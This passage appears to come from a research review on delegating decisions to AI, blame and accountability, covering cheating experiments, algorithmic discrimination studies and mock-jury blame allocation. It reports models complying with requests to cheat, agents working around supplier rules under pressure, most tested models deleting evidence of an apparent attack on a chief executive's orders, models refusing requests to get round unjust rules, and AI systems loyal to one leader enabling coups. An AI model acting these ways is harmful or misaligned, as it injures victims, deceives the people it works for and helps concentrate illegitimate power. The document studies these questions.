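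GPT-4 again complied with full cheating more often than people did, by 61% to 26%. The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues also shows what happened in the remaining cases:

| Agent asked for full cheating | Declared all income | Declared some | Declared none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 were equally likely to be completely honest but, unlike GPT-4, many people declared part of the income against their instructions. Some may have felt uneasy about declaring nothing, and others may have misread what the principal wanted, but either way the charity received something. Human agents can restrain a principal by obeying only partly as well as by refusing.

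The researchers then tried three messages to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on doing so "under any circumstances". They put each one either in the background instructions that a company can give a model or at the end of the user's request. All six versions made GPT-4 mostly honest, but only the ban at the end of the user's request did the same for the other three models. In the tax game, the milder messages also worked at the end of the request, except with Llama.

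It is hard to see who would use the most effective version, because a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add a sentence forbidding it, and a company that added one automatically would need to foresee each form of cheating. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, two of the researchers also call for interfaces that make it harder for people who delegate to hide behind the machine. The first study supports this, since five times as many people stayed honest when they wrote explicit rules as when they set the dial.

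### Tests of newer models

The language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. A more recent test used a far more serious order. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm and told them to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. In the messages, an employee discovers fraud, plans to tell the authorities and goes to meet the chief executive in the basement. The employee then writes to a colleague for help, saying they are stuck and bleeding. The chief executive later tells the AI agent that the employee has been dealt with permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

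Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026. Twelve of the 16 models followed the order in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. Many reasoned openly that the messages were evidence of a crime and deleted them for that reason. Four models never complied: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

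Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most informative case because it was also in the die-roll study. It complied with nearly every request to cheat for a few cents but never agreed to cover up an attack. A model's willingness to cheat in a petty game is evidently a poor guide to what it will do when the harm is serious and obvious. Rivasseau did not test people in the cover-up scenario, so the results can't show that employees would have behaved better. Some models may also have recognised the scenario as a test, and developers have since released newer models.

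Other research suggests that models are less careful when the harm is spread out. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tested requests for help with illegal acts under Chinese and American law. In over half of the legal scenarios, the models gave safe answers less than 65% of the time. They did worse when the act threatened the public interest or social order than when it harmed a particular person or someone's property. This is concerning because harms to the public often have no single victim who will complain.

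An agent may also break a rule without being asked to. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studied agents that chose suppliers for a company. The rules required a certified supplier, which could conflict with saving money. Under pressure to complete the task, agents found ways around the rules. This resembles the dial in the die-roll study, except that the principal may sincerely not have wanted any cheating. An outsider who sees only the instruction and the result would struggle to tell whether the principal had hoped the agent would cheat.

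### Whether delegators feel less responsible

If delegation makes cheating easier on the conscience, people who delegate should feel less guilty or less responsible. Tontrup and Sprigman note in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that people often hand self-interested decisions to other people to get this relief. It is much less clear whether the same is true of machines. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility in all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern.

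Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the institute's summary that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The behaviour in the experiments is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. People may have felt fully responsible and cheated anyway, or the dial may have made the dishonest choice harder to recognise as dishonest. After trying all the options, 74% of participants in the language-model studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. If delegating had been a great relief, more of them would probably have wanted to do it again.

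Delegation can also make people behave better, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) report in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone risks losing what they kept if the fund falls short. Contributing therefore helps protect the contributor too. In the die-roll game, a program could earn more than an honest person only by lying. How people use a machine seems to depend a good deal on what the situation rewards.

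The same paper also summarises a set of experiments in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human. Köbis and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary study in which principals picked an agent after seeing its past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Perhaps people are embarrassed to reveal their dishonesty to a human accomplice, who could tell others. If they are avoiding embarrassment rather than private guilt, that might help explain why the questions about guilt showed so little.

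### Refusal as a restraint on rulers and firms

Human agents can also refuse, and some researchers believe that this has restrained powerful people throughout history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and these people can disobey orders, individually or together, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler therefore can't do too much harm to the part of the population that soldiers come from. Officials restrain the state more quietly, by using their own judgment when they apply the law.

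AI that could do these jobs would weaken all of these restraints. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this is part of its appeal to governments, because a controlled AI system does not build its own power base or challenge its superiors out of conviction. They also argue that people can strike or refuse to work in an industry they think is harmful, but such an industry could easily use capable AI instead.

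Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has normally required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. A small group that could replace those people with AI systems would need far fewer accomplices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially concerned about AI systems made loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret.

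How much would be lost depends on how often people refuse, and the record is mixed. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) reports that 65% continued to the maximum, but only about 10% did when two other people in the room refused to go on. People therefore can't be relied on to refuse when they are alone with an authority, but refusal can spread quickly once somebody starts. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by humans have committed genocide. Officials also use their discretion to take bribes, so replacing them could reduce corruption as well as resistance.

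*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious objection to a forecast about all of civilisation, but a weaker one to the point about refusal, which requires only that AI become good enough to replace one government's police or clerks.

The main reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test that gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. If training can make such refusals dependable, an AI soldier might be a better safeguard than a human one, because it would not fear losing its salary or going to prison.

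However, the same paper calls these refusals fragile, and a request for advice on targeting civilians is about as clear as an unlawful order can be. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that real conflicts also have grey zones. An order to strike a building that may contain families is harder to judge. An agent's status may also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that AI agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the agent making the request had a higher status. Some of the requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, but the finding may still be relevant because most soldiers and clerks also have low status.

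Models also need to refuse the right orders. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. An official who behaved this way would help a bad government more than its citizens. Refusals may also reflect the interests of whoever has power over the developer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with influence campaigns like those that authoritarian states run abroad. For all but one of the Chinese models, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for factually grounded claims critical of China than for matched harmless claims.

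AI models are also easier to test for obedience than soldiers are. A ruler can't easily know in advance which soldiers will disobey, and this uncertainty is a reason for caution. In Rivasseau's experiment, 11 of the 16 models deleted evidence in either all ten runs or none. The experiment used one fixed prompt, so models would probably vary more in real use. Even so, a principal could try several models and keep one that obeys, much as participants in the die-roll research picked agents with a record of lying. A law requiring every available model to refuse certain orders would make this harder, though a government that trained its own model could still avoid the requirement.

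Refusal can expose wrongdoing too, because an employee who refuses may go to the police or a newspaper. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A written prompt and a log of the agent's actions could help investigators trace a harm to the principal, if they can get the records. In Rivasseau's scenario, most of the models obeyed the order to destroy the records.

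The die-roll task gives either side only limited support. It shows that many people will turn down a dishonest request even when this costs them money, and that popular models from 2023 and 2024 usually would not. But the people were strangers working online for a few cents, with no commander present and no punishment for disobedience. Their refusal rate is weak evidence of how soldiers would act, because both the pressure to obey and the harm that might provoke a refusal are much greater in an army. The experiments with prohibitions offer some support for the view that AI can be made to refuse, since adding one sentence changed what the models did, but a state or company that controls its own AI could just as easily leave that sentence out.

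## Discrimination by hiring and public-service algorithms

When neither an employee nor an AI agent refuses a harmful order, restraint depends on how people react afterwards. Discrimination is a good test of that reaction because a prejudiced manager and a badly trained program can do the same wrong. In 2014 Amazon began developing software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and marked down any CV containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon discovered the bias in 2015, according to *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report for the research organisation RAND. The company later scrapped the program and says it never used it.

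*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the Amazon case with accusations that Walmart underpaid women and passed them over for promotion. Amazon's software seemed to cause less anger than Walmart's managers. The two cases differ in many other ways, so the researchers ran eight studies to test whether people were less angry because the discrimination came from a machine.

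### The outrage deficit

Most of the studies used a story about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hires almost none of the many women who apply for its engineering jobs. The cause is the first stage of hiring, in which each application receives one to five stars and only the highest-rated go to a committee of executives. Some participants read that a human resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars than men, while others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

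In the first study, 230 Americans rated how discriminatory this was on a 100-point scale. The average was 80 for the algorithm and 89 for the specialist, so most people recognised discrimination in both. The gap was wider for motive, with prejudice rated at 72 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm.

The second study measured outrage by asking 770 participants how strongly they agreed that the discriminatory actions made them angry, outraged and disgusted. The average score was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a gap that Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. Using an algorithm reduced outrage by about a sixth, but a score of 61 still indicates a good deal of anger.

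The gap was not statistically significant among the first 240 people recruited, so the researchers recruited more, and they did the same in a later study. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a chance finding more likely, but the researchers registered the additions in advance, and the results hold under a stricter statistical test. Five further experiments on race, age and gender also found a deficit of between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary).

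The smallest of these gaps came from the largest and most representative sample, about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom. The gap in blame between human and machine drivers was also smallest in the most representative sample. Among the British participants, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was only borderline. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it deserves a proper test because the people an employer has discriminated against are the most likely to complain or sue.

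### Whether perceived prejudice explains it

Bigman and colleagues think that algorithms cause less outrage because people don't see them as prejudiced. In the second study, the difference in outrage disappeared once they accounted for how prejudiced participants thought the decision-maker was. But this is only a correlation, and participants who were less angry for another reason might also have rated the decision-maker as less prejudiced.

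A later study therefore varied the apparent prejudice directly. Its 783 American and Canadian participants imagined that a hiring program at Amazon, or a human specialist, had penalised women. Some also read about the outside company that made the program. In one version, men had founded and still ran this company, which was known for hostility to women and paid them less than men. In another, women had founded and ran it, and it paid both sexes the same. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

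| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm whose maker was not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known for equality | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The deficit disappeared when participants knew that a sexist company had made the algorithm. They may have suspected the programmers of building in their own prejudice or, as Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, they may simply have disliked the company and let this affect all their answers.

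To try to rule this out, the researchers left the programmers out of the story and varied how human the algorithm seemed. Some of the 737 participants read that it formed tastes and opinions like a person, and others read that it was a tool for calculation. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 points, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which cancelled out the effect of perceived prejudice. That may be true, but they had predicted that outrage would rise. Perceived prejudice is probably part of the explanation, but increasing it does not reliably make people angrier.

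Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain why people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies, who imagined that their own employer had discriminated. Outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 when an algorithm was involved and 6.60 when a person was. The gap was largest among workers who said they knew a lot about AI and absent among those who said they knew little. Perhaps the better-informed workers thought of bias as a fault in the data, but Bigman and colleagues did not ask them about this.

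The results also give employers an incentive to choose software suppliers with good reputations. Changing the supplier's reputation altered outrage by 0.87 points, more than twice the difference between a human and an algorithm of unknown origin. Bigman and colleagues point out that software companies could reduce public outrage by hiring diverse teams of programmers. Such teams may also write fairer software. But if they don't, the supplier's reputation will reduce outrage at a product that discriminates just as much as competing products.

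### Blame and credit for the company

Anger at a decision restrains the company only if it reaches the company. In one study, Bigman and colleagues asked 458 Americans how outraged they were at AeonTech itself, before and after telling them about the discrimination:

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
| Human specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

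Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so their outrage had less room to rise. Bigman and colleagues count the smaller increase as an outrage deficit. The final level of outrage matters more to the company, however, and using an algorithm gave it no protection on that measure, since the difference between 64.5 and 60.2 was not statistically significant.

Using an algorithm did reduce the blame on a company slightly when 211 participants judged two firms side by side, one with a human screener and one with an algorithm. When both firms discriminated, the one with the algorithm scored 54 on a combined measure of blame, anger and support for punishment, compared with 60 for the other. When both hired unusually many women, the firm with the algorithm scored 42 for praise, reward and approval, compared with 51. The algorithm therefore reduced credit more than blame, unlike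 in the earlier experiment on German mayors and local services.

Participants' views of the company differed most on its legal liability. They read that a group of rejected women was suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 points when a human had rated the women and 49 when an algorithm had. A drop from well above the scale's midpoint to just below it could matter a great deal to a jury.

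But participants also read that this kind of claim requires discriminatory intent, which people tend to think an algorithm lacks. American law also allows disparate impact claims, which concern unequal results and do not require proof of intent. The study did not cover those, so it can't show that juries would be more lenient towards algorithms in discrimination cases generally. All 225 participants were also men, whereas a real jury would normally include women. The researchers chose only men because they wanted to know how people outside the affected group would respond.

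### Why other studies disagree

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before they collected the data.

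*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) contradicts the outrage studies more directly. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Yochanan Bigman co-wrote both papers, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the conflicting results.

One possible reason for the Dutch result is that people expect more from a government than from a company, but none of these experiments tested this by changing only the type of organisation. The RAND survey of 5,000 Americans allows a rough comparison because it covered both an employer's hiring decision and a state agency's decision on unemployment benefits. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly than the human in both cases, which gives little support to the idea that only public bodies get blamed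 for their algorithms.

Nationality is not a very convincing explanation either. Bigman and colleagues found an outrage deficit in the United States, Britain and Norway. The Dutch may be unusually wary because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, surveyed Dutch civil servants after the scandal had made people more aware of algorithmic bias. Yet most of the 958 Dutch adults surveyed for *Who is the fairest of them all?* assumed that automated systems decide more fairly than people do, which is much the same belief that Bigman and colleagues think underlies the outrage deficit.

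Recent evidence suggests that algorithms still get some leniency, even as people have become more familiar with AI. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States invented news reports about discrimination against women. In both countries, participants thought discrimination by AI was less of a threat to women than discrimination by humans. The Turkish averages were 4.52 for AI and 5.56 for humans on a seven-point scale. The study measured perceived threat rather than outrage, so it is not an exact replication, but it makes it less likely that the outrage deficit had disappeared by 2025.

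The difference between the studies' questions probably explains more. Bigman and colleagues mostly asked how angry people were about an act, whereas Alon-Barkat and colleagues asked who was responsible. A public body must treat citizens equally whether it uses officials or software, so people can hold it responsible without thinking that anyone was prejudiced. When Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company, they too found no significant difference in the final level. The difference in questions doesn't explain everything, because Bigman and colleagues' side-by-side comparison and the liability study did find that the company benefited.

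It also matters whether the harm looks like a mistake or like prejudice. Neither story in the RAND survey clearly involved discrimination. In one, an employer rejected a well-qualified applicant for unknown reasons. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an unemployed person's claim as possible fraud and denied it.

| Who decided | Thought the job decision process unfair | Thought the benefits decision process unfair |
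|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 65% | 70% |
| Human | 23% | 42% |

Treyger and colleagues suggest that people allow human decision-makers some error but treat an algorithm's error as evidence of a bad process. Their respondents were also much more likely to doubt an algorithm's accuracy than a human's. However, among those who thought the hiring process unfair, 73% suspected bias when a human had decided, compared with 63% when an algorithm had. This fits the findings of Bigman and colleagues quite well. People seem to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes, but less harshly for prejudice.

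In the four studies by Surdel and colleagues, however, people saw more prejudice in the algorithm. In the seven studies reported in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022), participants instead tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than people, because they thought of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. That assumption could reverse once people learn that discrimination has happened, since somebody who expects a program to be neutral may conclude that a sexist programmer must have interfered with it. Details of the story may also decide the result of the comparison, since people in the experiment with the sexist software company attributed as much prejudice to the algorithm as to a human. Surdel and colleagues presented their findings as a conference poster, and the outrage deficit is supported by more studies with more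 varied samples. But their result is a good reason not to treat the deficit as a fixed feature of how people think.

### Buying software and taking advice

Alon-Barkat and colleagues did find that participants held a public body less responsible when someone else had developed the discriminatory algorithm. But an agency that buys software still chooses it, decides what to use it for and acts on the results. It could also test the software on past cases before using it on citizens. In the path model of blame, the agency has the duty and often the ability to prevent the harm, whoever wrote the code.

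Some of the difference may be fair. A supplier that hides a fault from its customers deserves blame for it, and an agency with its own programmers is better placed to find one. But voters can remove a minister and have no such power over a software company. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing technology could weaken accountability. The studies of street maintenance had conflicting results on whether contracting out a service protects politicians. The Dutch result suggests that some responsibility can shift even when an agency buys only the decision system and officials still run the service.

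*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people blamed the designers and users of an AI system more when they considered its decisions unfair or harmful, but that these judgments made little or no difference to how much they blamed the system itself. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much blame anyone received. An explanation alone may therefore not change whom people blame, although companies and governments often promise explainable AI as a form of accountability.

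Often an algorithm only advises, and an official or manager makes the decision. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?*, a 2022 MIT study, tested how people assign responsibility in such cases, using stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the result suggested racial bias. Participants held the biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had given advice, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate than people in these fields.

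However, advice from a human reduced responsibility by about as much, so a manager gains no extra protection by consulting a machine instead of a colleague. A colleague, though, takes time, may disagree and can be blamed later. Software can advise on every application at little cost, so managers can have this protection for thousands of decisions a day. The effect may differ for judges, whose duty to decide personally is much more explicit.

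### From ratings to lawsuits

A rating of 61 instead of 73 does not by itself hurt a company. Customers would have to leave, employees quit, or applicants sue, and none of these experiments measured such behaviour. They cover only the middle steps of political feedback. The Dutch experiment concerns tracing the harm to an organisation, and the outrage studies concern anger. None of them tests whether the harm becomes known, because the researchers told participants about it. Somebody examined AeonTech's hiring, but employers rarely tell real applicants why they rejected them, and a woman who gets two stars from a program may never learn that it rates men more highly.

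The RAND survey comes closest to measuring a sanction. Treyger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the decision had been made about them and to say how likely they were to take various steps. The table shows how many of those who thought the decision process unfair considered each step likely.

| Decision and who made it | Complain or appeal | Sue individually | Join a class action | Do nothing |
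|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, algorithm | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| Job, human | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Benefits, algorithm | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% | 23.8% |
| Benefits, human | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% | 32.6% |

In both stories, respondents were somewhat more willing to join a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many people) against an algorithm's decision. In the benefits story, they were also more likely to complain or appeal. The differences for individual lawsuits were not significant. Treyger and colleagues conclude that the obscurity of algorithms is unlikely to discourage people from seeking redress.

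The table understates how much more opposition the algorithm faced, because far more people thought its decisions unfair in the first place. In the job story, the share of all respondents who thought the process unfair and would probably join a class action was

Algorithm: 0.653 × 0.480 ≈ 31%

H: 0.234 × 0.417 ≈ 10%

On these figures, an employer that used an algorithm would face three times as many potential claimants. The two groups may also differ, since people who object to an ordinary rejection by a human could be unusually suspicious or litigious. That makes it hard to say how much the algorithm affected people's willingness to sue once they felt wronged.

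People who say they would sue may not do so, since a lawsuit takes money, time and evidence. Some respondents said they were likely to take no action and also likely to take at least one of the legal steps. The survey is better evidence that people think an algorithm's decision can be challenged than of how many would challenge it.

Other studies of what people intend to do are no more conclusive. The Norwegian technology workers were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but the study found no significant difference in how much they wanted their company to apologise, hold an internal audit or try to hire more women. With only 155 people, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

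Akay and colleagues asked people how willing they were to donate, protest and sign petitions for women's equal treatment. Willingness did not differ among people who had read about AI discrimination, human discrimination or an unrelated subject. If reading about human discrimination didn't make people more willing to act, the experiment could hardly show whether AI discrimination has a weaker effect. Willingness was already high, especially among Turkish women, who averaged almost 6 out of 7. Recent murders of women had been prominent in the Turkish news.

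People may react more strongly if they know that a company chose a biased system deliberately. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, described companies choosing between an accurate but gender-biased algorithm and a fairer but less accurate one. Choosing the biased algorithm provoked moral emotions such as anger, which made people more inclined to speak badly of the company. The researchers did not compare this with a biased human manager, so the result doesn't show that the outrage deficit disappears. It does suggest that critics could damage a company's reputation more by revealing what its managers knew when they chose the software than by publicising the bias alone.

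In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued a company that supplies hiring software to many employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* describes the case as continuing. Suing the supplier could make it harder for employers to escape the consequences of discrimination by buying their software, since a ruling against one supplier could affect all of its customers. But such a lawsuit would do less to make an individual employer check what it buys, unless the employer also had to pay.

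## Harm by companies' AI agents

Courts can make a company or its software supplier pay for harm, but not the software itself, because an AI system owns nothing and is not a legal person. American juries often divide fault by percentage, as the jury in Benavides v. Tesla did, and their verdict forms list only people and organisations. Jurors who think the machine deserves some of the blame must therefore assign its share to someone on the form. The company that ran the machine pays more if jurors assign the share to it, and less if they assign it to the victim, whose award is then reduced.

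### Where jurors put the machine's share

Real verdict forms leave out the AI, so they do not show how much blame jurors would have given it. To measure this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, first with the AI on the form and then without it (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). They call the shift of blame from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage".

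Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In each, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system called GenAIZ and the company that developed and deployed it. The company had little to do with the harm in two of the cases. In the fake kidnapping case, a fan made recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with GenAIZ, and a scammer played one of the recordings to her husband, who paid a ransom without phoning her. In the weight-loss case, a man passed on a diet from GenAIZ with his own advice to fast, which put a friend with a kidney condition in hospital. The friend had ignored GenAIZ's warning to see a doctor.

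The company was more involved in the other two cases. In the leaked manuscript case, an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to GenAIZ. The company trained the system on the novel, other users received long passages from it, and the author lost a book deal. In the data loss case, a restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix a slow website, and it freed space on the server by deleting the records of an electronics shop that used the same server. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

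Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which people are at fault if they did not take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. In phase one, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In phase two, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In phase three, they learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault again.

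Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 individual judgments (25%), ranging from about 10% in the weight-loss case to 40% in the manuscript case. Some jurors treated the AI almost as an independent culprit. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another gave it 35% but noted that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Participants' beliefs about how capable AI systems are of planning or feeling had almost no bearing on how much they blamed GenAIZ.

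When the AI came off the form, blame leaked in either 73% or 27% of the judgments that had blamed it. The range is so wide because the two figures rest on different assumptions about where the AI's share should have gone. Three jurors in the manuscript case show the difference. They gave identical answers in phase one and different ones in phase two:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
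| All three jurors, phase one | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, phase two | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, phase two | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, phase two | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. The higher figure includes this as leakage because the victim and the user took on blame that could have gone to the deployer, while the lower figure excludes it because neither ended up with more than a proportional share. Juror C's allocation counts as leakage in both figures because it more than doubled the victim's fault and reduced the deployer's.

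By the stricter standard, in which the deployer should absorb everything, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, it leaked in 26 of 95. (Two judgments drop out because they had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve.)

American law offers some support for both standards. An employer is normally liable for an employee's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault. If courts treated an AI agent as an employee, the deployer would likewise be liable for the agent's share. But when one of several defendants is bankrupt, courts usually divide that defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, as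 juror B did. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of unfairness to victims, because in most of those judgments the deployer was still assigned at least roughly its proportional share.

The 27% is better evidence that some people protect the deployer at the expense of the victim or user, but it is only 7% of all judgments in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers with the AI still on the form, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering rather than from removing the AI. Juror C, for instance, may have decided that the author had been careless.

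### What leakage costs the victim

Suppose a juror assigns 30% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the AI, 40% to the deployer, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. Once the AI is off the form, the other three shares add up to 70%. Scaling them up in proportion raises the victim's share to

10 ÷ 70 ≈ 14.3%

In most states, a victim's own fault reduces compensation by the same percentage, so this victim could recover about $85,700. If the juror assigns the AI's 30% to the deployer instead, the victim's fault stays at 10% and the victim could recover $90,000. The table adds the worst case, in which the juror assigns the whole 30% to the victim, and shows how the result depends on local law and on whether the user can pay.

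| | AI's share split in proportion | AI's share goes to the deployer | AI's share goes to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defendants can pay | $85,700 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| The user has no money, and each defendant owes only its own share | $57,100 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| The user has no money, and the deployer must cover the user's share | $85,700 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Any fault by the victim bars recovery | $0 | $0 | $0 |

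The last row shows contributory negligence, which a few states, including Maryland, still use. This victim gets nothing no matter who receives the AI's share of the blame, because the juror had already found the victim 10% at fault. Under this rule, leakage reduces compensation most when the victim starts with no fault, since moving a single percentage point from the AI to the victim would cut the compensation from $100,000 to nothing.

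Other states bar recovery only if the victim bears at least half of the fault. In those states, even splitting the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' fault can cost the victim the entire award. If a juror assigns 40% to the victim, 40% to the deployer and 20% to the AI, the split raises the victim's share to 50%, and the victim loses the $60,000 they would have received if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share.

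The amount the deployer owes matters for deterrence. If each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer in the main example owes $70,000 if it is held responsible for its machine and $57,100 after a proportional split, which is 18% less for the same conduct.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full compensation from either of them. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would not help when blame shifts to the victim, because the compensation is first reduced by the victim's own share of the blame.

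One objection is that jurors might assign a rich company a little fault just so the victim gets paid. Phase three tested this by showing participants how their fault percentages would change the payments. Participants assigned to the joint and several liability rule had initially given the deployer no fault in 58 judgments. They changed only two of these after learning that 1% of fault could make the deployer pay the full amount. Across the four rules with such a threshold, participants crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without a threshold.

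The few who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money in their explanations. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which raised the compensation from nothing to $51,000, and called the change a small adjustment. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to the 51% needed to make it pay for everyone, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, a promise that wasn't in the case.

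These results make widespread manipulation by jurors look unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. For one of the rules, the margin of error extends to a shift of almost 15 percentage points in the victim's favour. The jurors all had university degrees, worked alone, did not know whether the company was rich and did not face a real victim.

### Blaming the user, the AI and the developer

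In the mock trials, any fault that jurors assigned to the AI left less for everyone else. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) instead asked people in Britain and the United States to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In all five studies, someone loses money because an AI system, or in one study a person, hacks into bank accounts. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each.

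The second study varied how much the user had decided. These are the average ratings:

| What happened | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

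Users who gave the AI a goal instead of an order received 37 points less blame. In the die-roll experiments, the same kind of vague instruction made people more willing to cheat, so setting a goal may make people feel less guilty as well as lead others to blame them less. Some of this leniency is deserved, because a person who asks for money has not asked for a crime, but a user who secretly hoped for the crime would also receive it.

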